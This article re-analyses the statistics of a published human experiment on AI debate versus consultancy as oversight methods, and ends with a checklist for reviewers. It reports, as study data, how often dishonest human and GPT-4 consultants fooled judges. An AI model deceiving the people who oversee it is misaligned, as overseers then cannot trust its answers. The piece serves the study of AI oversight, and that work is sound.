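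In a registered report, a journal reviews the question, design and analysis plan before the researchers collect data, and agrees to publish the study whatever it finds, provided they follow the plan. If twelve judges are too few, reviewers can point this out while there is still time to recruit more. An ordinary preregistration makes the plan public, but no journal has agreed to publish the study, so the researchers or the reviewers can still lose interest after a disappointing result.

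The main drawback of registered reports is delay. Review can take months, and the AI model in the plan may be out of date before the first judge starts work. Researchers can reduce this problem by registering a rule for choosing the model instead of naming one. Many oversight experiments also appear at machine-learning conferences, whose reviewers normally see papers that already include results. A team that can't use a registered report can preregister the study, commit publicly to a date for releasing the results, and post them even if no conference accepts the paper.

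Replications of null results need the same care. *The replication of equivalence studies* (2022) warns that a second non-significant result doesn't confirm the first, since both studies may have been too small. If the original claim was that debate makes no useful difference, both studies need to pass an equivalence test.

Sharing data makes small studies more valuable, even when they are inconclusive on their own. The most useful format has one row per judgment, with codes for the judge, question and source text, plus the method, the order of presentation, and the answers before and after. Parrish and colleagues released the judgments from their single-turn experiment, so anyone can calculate the interval that the paper omits.

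## Checking a published headline result step by step

The best-known human result on debate comes from Michael and colleagues, who found that judges were right in 84% of debates between humans and 74% of consultancies with a human consultant (p = 0.04). It was the first experiment to use consultancy as a baseline, according to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a later talk by one of the team. Readers can check most of the result using only the numbers in the paper.

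### Recovering the counts

The paper reports accuracy as whole percentages, but a recalculation needs counts. For 154 human debates, 84% could mean 129 or 130 correct judgments, which leaves 25 or 24 mistakes. The researchers tagged every wrong judgment with its causes, and in the paper's table of errors the percentages for debates (4, 8, 13, 17, 21, 25 and so on) are all rounded multiples of 1/24. 13% would be impossible with 25 mistakes, so there were 24 mistakes and 130 correct judgments. The percentages for consultancies are all rounded multiples of 1/25.

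| Condition | Right | Wrong | Total | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 130 | 24 | 154 | 84.4% |
| Human consultancy | 71 | 25 | 96 | 74.0% |
| AI debate | 68 | 19 | 87 | 78.2% |
| AI consultancy | 61 | 15 | 76 | 80.3% |

The counts in the AI rows are the only whole numbers that round to the published percentages. The four totals add up to 413, as they should, but an appendix table lists 155 human debates instead of 154.

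### Five p-values for one difference

The difference between the two human conditions is 10.5 points. The ordinary test of two proportions assumes that both conditions share the same true accuracy, which it estimates as 201/250, or 80.4%. The standard error is then

√(0.804 × 0.196 × (1/154 + 1/96)) ≈ 5.2 points.

The difference is 2.03 standard errors from zero, so p ≈ 0.043, which matches the published value. Other standard calculations give slightly different answers:

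| Calculation | p |
|---|---|
| Two proportions, no correction | 0.043 |
| The paper's mixed model, which allows for judges | 0.0487 |
| Fisher's exact test | 0.0499 |
| Two proportions, with a separate variance for each condition | 0.051 |
| Two proportions, with a continuity correction | 0.063 |

The usual confidence interval is based on the fourth calculation and runs from just below 0 to 21 points. The continuity correction reduces the difference slightly because counts can change only in whole steps. Many statisticians consider the correction too cautious, but R's standard function for this test applies it by default. A researcher who kept the default would have reported a non-significant result, with p = 0.06.

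These calculations are all valid and show nearly the same strength of evidence, but some give p-values below 0.05 and others above it. The word "significant" in the abstract therefore depends on a choice of calculation that few readers would notice.

### Changing one judgment

The plain test would give p ≈ 0.059 if one correct debate judgment had been wrong, and p ≈ 0.066 if one wrong consultancy judgment had been right. One change in the other direction would lower p to about 0.03. Even the discrepancy between 154 and 155 debates matters, because p ≈ 0.040 if the judge in the extra debate was right and p ≈ 0.056 if the judge was wrong.

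Medical researchers use the fragility index for this kind of check. *The statistical significance of randomized controlled trial results is frequently fragile* (Walsh, Srinathan and colleagues, 2014) defines it as the smallest number of patients whose outcomes would have to change for a significant result to lose significance. In 399 trials from leading medical journals, the median index was 8, and a quarter of the trials had an index of 3 or less. One trial of magnesium for suspected heart attacks had 2,316 patients, p = 0.04 and an index of 1. Three years later, a magnesium trial with more than 58,000 patients found no benefit.

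The debate result also has an index of 1. In many studies, the outcomes that could reverse the result belong to a small and unusual group. Alexander, Baer and colleagues (2026) try to fix this weakness in *Fragility measures for typical cases*. Their index is the smallest number of outcomes for which more than half of all possible sets of that size could reverse the result. It is also 1 here, because changing any one of the 130 correct debate judgments or the 25 wrong consultancy judgments would reverse the result, and these make up 62% of the 250 judgments.

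A reader complained to Andrew Gelman that the fragility index is still all about significance, and Gelman (2017), in *Fragility index is too fragile*, agreed, calling it a clever idea "built on a foundation of sand." *The weakness of fragility index exposed* adds that even fairly large studies with good power can get low values, and compares the index to calculating power after the experiment. An index of 1 mostly repeats the information that p is close to 0.05, but the index is useful because it is measured in judgments, which readers can compare with the known errors in the data.

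In this experiment, those errors involve far more than one judgment. After each debate, the debaters rated whether the official answer was correct. They rated it completely arguable about 10% of the time and leaned towards the other answer another 3% of the time. If those ratings are spread evenly across the debates, the answer key is in doubt for about 20 of the 154.

Correcting the answer key could also strengthen the result. The researchers attributed three debate mistakes and one consultancy mistake to bad questions, and leaving those four out lowers p to about 0.025. But they looked for bad questions only among the mistakes. A fair correction would also remove the bad questions that judges happened to get right.

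### Repeated judges, stories and experts

The plain test treats the 250 sessions as independent, but Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't, because the same 19 people took part repeatedly and most stories appeared in several sessions. The appendix contains two checks.

The first is a logistic mixed model of all four conditions that lets both skill and the difference between conditions vary from judge to judge. For a typical judge, its estimates imply accuracies of about 86% in debate and 75% in consultancy, with p = 0.0487 for the difference. Software for these models usually computes p-values from the normal distribution. Using the t-distribution for 19 judges would raise this p-value to about 0.06.

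The model also estimates how much the gap between human debate and human consultancy varies between judges, a figure that is hard to find elsewhere. The estimate corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 9 or 10 points, close to the 8 points assumed in the twelve-judge study, but it is rough because there are so few judges.

The second check is whether some stories or questions were much harder than others. If some stories were, judgments about the same story would vary less than judgments in general. The researchers found no clear sign of this, but with about three debates per story, they could have detected only a strong effect. A correlation of 0.05 between judgments about the same story would lower the variance within stories by only 5%, which is too little to detect in this much data, but it would raise the plain test's p-value from 0.043 to about 0.049. A correlation of 0.1 would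 raise it to 0.055.

Neither check accounts for differences between the experts who argued. An expert who was especially good at lying and served as a consultant many times would lower accuracy in all of those sessions. If judges and questions vary as much as assumed for the twelve-judge study, that variation alone would raise the standard error from 5.3 to about 6.0 points and p to about 0.08.

Individual judges can matter a lot. The two best were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged, while accuracy in the other 118 was 80%. The 6-point advantage that remains without their debates is an unfair estimate for debate, because it leaves out the best performers after the fact. A proper comparison would also leave out the same two people's consultancies, and anyone can make it with the data that Michael, Rein and Bowman (2023) deposited in New York University's public archive.

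### How the sessions were collected

A p-value cannot correct for differences in how the two conditions were run. Data collection lasted from February to August 2023, but the team developed the consultancy condition only in June and added the AI experts in July. Human debate therefore ran for several months before consultancy began, and some participants left or joined in between.

This timing could have favoured either debate or consultancy. By the time regular feedback sessions began, participants were experienced at judging human debates but still learning how to judge consultancies, which would favour debate. But every consultancy took place after months of practice at questioning experts about these kinds of stories, which would favour consultancy. The mixed model adjusts for differences between judges but not for when the sessions took place. Comparing only the sessions from June onwards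 would be a better check, although it would leave fewer debates.

Six of the 19 participants were members of the research team. Judges couldn't see who was arguing, but they knew whether they were reading a debate or a consultancy, and the researchers among them knew what the team hoped to find. A leaderboard rewarded accurate judgments in both conditions, which reduces the risk of bias but doesn't remove it. Repeating the analysis without the researchers' judgments would show how much they affect the result.

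The paper gives no target sample size. The team collected as much data as time, staff and engineering allowed, and nothing suggests that they stopped because the result had become significant, but only a stopping rule fixed in advance would have ruled that out. This matters because correcting for even one early look at the data could raise the p-value from 0.04 to above 0.05.

Exclusions raise a similar problem. The researchers report results only for questions that earlier readers had marked as needing more than a sentence or two of context. This is a sensible way to focus on hard questions, but they don't say whether they applied the filter before or after collecting the sessions, or how many sessions it removed. If the public files include the removed sessions, a reviewer can add them back.

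### Six pairs or one

Of the six pairs of conditions, the human contrast has the smallest p-value:

| Pair | Difference (points) | p | Holm-adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate minus human consultancy | 10.5 | 0.043 | 0.26 |
| Human debate minus AI debate | 6.3 | 0.22 | 1 |
| Human consultancy minus AI consultancy | −6.3 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Human debate minus AI consultancy | 4.2 | 0.43 | 1 |
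| Human consultancy minus AI debate | −4.2 | 0.51 | 1 |
| AI debate minus AI consultancy | −2.1 | 0.74 | 1 |

If all six pairs belong in one family, nothing in the experiment is significant.

A good reply is that the experiment was built around the first pair. The researchers hired competitive debaters to test debate with the strongest experts available, and they describe the human conditions as their main results. Nobody would have based a headline on human debate beating AI consultancy, so readers don't need a correction for that pair.

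There is a stronger case for correcting across a family of two contrasts, the human one and the AI one. According to the abstract, debate helps a judge find the truth, and an advantage for debate in the AI conditions would also have supported that claim. If debate had shown an advantage only there, the researchers might have written a similar abstract with different numbers. Correcting for both contrasts gives an adjusted p-value of about 0.09 for the human one.

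A dated plan naming the human contrast as the main one would have settled whether the p-value of 0.043 needed correction, but the paper mentions no preregistration. The theory behind the experiment makes it more believable that the researchers planned one contrast than six. Accepting 0.043 without correction is reasonable, but it relies on the researchers' account of what they intended.

### "No difference" with AI experts

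In the results section, the researchers correctly say that they did not detect a significant difference for the AI conditions, in which GPT-4 played the experts. In the introduction, they make the stronger claim that they "find no difference between debate and consultancy".

The 95% interval for debate's advantage runs from about −15 to +10 points. Its upper end almost equals the gain in the human conditions, and a gain of 5 points is well inside it. With 87 debates and 76 consultancies, the experiment had only about a 35% chance of detecting a true 10-point advantage. The AI conditions are therefore weak evidence about whether debate between AI systems was useful, and even weaker evidence about current systems, since the model dates from 2023.

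### The claim about skill

The abstract also claims that accuracy goes up in debate and down in consultancy as the experts become more skilled. If true, this would make debate more valuable as AI systems improve. The evidence is that debate accuracy was 6.3 points higher with human experts than with GPT-4, while consultancy accuracy was 6.3 points lower.

Neither change is significant (p = 0.22 and p = 0.33), and the claim needs both. A weaker version of it is that skill increases debate's advantage over consultancy. That version is an interaction, and the counts are enough to test it:

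difference in advantages = 10.5 − (−2.1) = 12.6 points

SE = √(5.35² + 6.36²) ≈ 8.3 points.

The result is p ≈ 0.13, with an interval from about −4 to 29 points. Detecting an interaction of this size with 80% power would take about 325 sessions in each of the four conditions, or 1,300 altogether, if the sessions were independent.

The difference between human and AI consultants is clearer when the consultancies are split by honesty. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for dishonest AI consultants. If half of the consultants in each group were dishonest, the difference has p ≈ 0.007. This comparison is exploratory and doesn't show that debate resists skilled liars, but it is the best evidence in the paper that skill matters, and it fits the researchers' explanation that GPT-4 was bad at arguing for wrong answers.

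Even a significant interaction would be hard to attribute to skill, because people and GPT-4 also differed in other ways. For example, more than a quarter of the quoted text in AI consultancies repeated earlier quotations, compared with 2% in human ones. An experiment on skill would vary the ability of one kind of expert and keep everything else the same.

The abstract also uses an analysis of errors to support the claim about skill. It attributes 46% of the mistakes in debates (11 of 24, 95% interval about 28% to 65%) to the honest debater and 52% of the mistakes in consultancies (13 of 25, 95% interval about 34% to 70%) to hidden evidence. With more skill, the first kind of mistake should become less common and the second more common. Members of the team assigned the causes themselves. The categories can help improve the protocol, but they can't show what would happen with better debaters.

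### What a repeat would probably find

If the true accuracies are exactly 84.4% and 74.0%, another team repeating the experiment with the same number of independent sessions has about a 53% chance of a significant result. This is the "observed power" that Hoenig and Heisey criticised, so it gives no information beyond the p-value, but many readers would expect a replication to succeed nearly every time.

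The real chance is probably lower. With 96 consultancies and 154 debates, a difference had to be at least about 10 points to be significant, and the observed difference was 10.5. If debate's true advantage were 5 points, only an estimate at least twice that large could have been significant.

| Assumed true accuracies | Chance that a repeat of the same size is significant | Sessions per condition for 80% power |
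|---|---|---|
| 84.4% and 74.0% | 53% | 233 |
| 79% and 74% | About 15% | About 1,125 |

These figures assume independent sessions, so a real replication would need more. A failed replication of the original size would be weak evidence against debate, since it would happen nearly half the time even if the published estimate were exactly right.

### Rewriting the headline

The second headline result in the paper's abstract is that debates are more efficient than consultancies because they are 68% as long. The evidence for a difference in length is much stronger than the evidence on accuracy. Human debates averaged 2.7 rounds and human consultancies averaged 4.0. If the sessions are independent, the 95% interval for the difference of 1.3 rounds is about 0.8 to 1.8.

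The 68% figure counts rounds, and debate rounds contained more text than consultancy rounds. Multiplying the average number of rounds by the average text per round gives about 3,560 characters for a debate and 4,020 for a consultancy. Debates were therefore 89% as long as consultancies, so a judge saved much less reading than the abstract suggests.

A headline that fits the data would be:

"In 250 sessions with 19 participants, judges were right in 84% of human debates and 74% of human consultancies (difference 10 percentage points, 95% interval 0 to 21, treating sessions as independent). Debates were about one round shorter. We could not determine whether debate helps when GPT-4 plays the experts, or whether debate's advantage grows with the experts' skill."

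With the prior used for the twelve-judge study (standard deviation 10 points), debate's estimated advantage over consultancy shrinks to about 8 points, and the probability that debate is better is about 96%. That probability accounts for chance variation between independent sessions, but not for the months when only one condition was running.

Later experiments support the direction of the result more strongly than the original p-value does. Khan and colleagues found the same 10-point advantage with nearly four times as many judgments. Rahman and colleagues also found an advantage of about 10 points, though their debate judges were more practised. Carro and colleagues' comparison of final accuracies favoured debate but did not reach significance. A reviewer in 2023 had none of this evidence and could reasonably have asked for the interval in the abstract and a more cautious claim about skill.

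*Empirical Progress on Debate* also omits the interval. It says debate did "significantly better than consultancy" and acknowledges that this was in only one domain.

### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer can do most of these checks with a calculator and the paper's own tables. The sixth requires the individual judgments.

1. **State the contrast.** Write the headline as one difference between two conditions, with the number of judgments behind it. Ignore the study's total sample size.
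2. **Recover the counts.** Convert percentages into whole numbers of right and wrong judgments. Check that they agree with the text, tables and appendix.
3. **Recalculate.** Work out the difference, its 95% interval and its p-value. If p is between 0.01 and 0.10, try a second standard test.
4. **Change one judgment.** Move one result in each direction. Compare the number needed to reverse the conclusion with the number of doubtful answers, exclusions and missing sessions.
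5. **Look for repetition.** Count the judges, questions, source texts and human experts. Check which of them the analysis allows for.
6. **Leave people out.** Repeat the analysis without each judge in turn, and without any researchers who took part.
7. **Check the assignment.** Find out who decided which judges and questions went into each condition, and whether all the conditions ran over the same period.
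8. **Find the plan.** Look for a dated sample size, stopping rule, exclusion rule and main contrast. Ask how many sessions each exclusion removed.
9. **Choose the family.** List the contrasts that could have supplied the same headline, and correct for those.
10. **Test the comparisons.** For every claim of "no difference", read the interval. For every claim that an effect is larger in one group, test the difference between the groups.
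11. **Consider exaggeration.** Calculate the smallest difference that could have been significant. If the published one is only slightly larger, expect the true effect to be smaller.
12. **Rewrite the abstract.** Put the estimate, interval and population into one sentence. If it supports less than the published sentence does, ask the researchers to change theirs.
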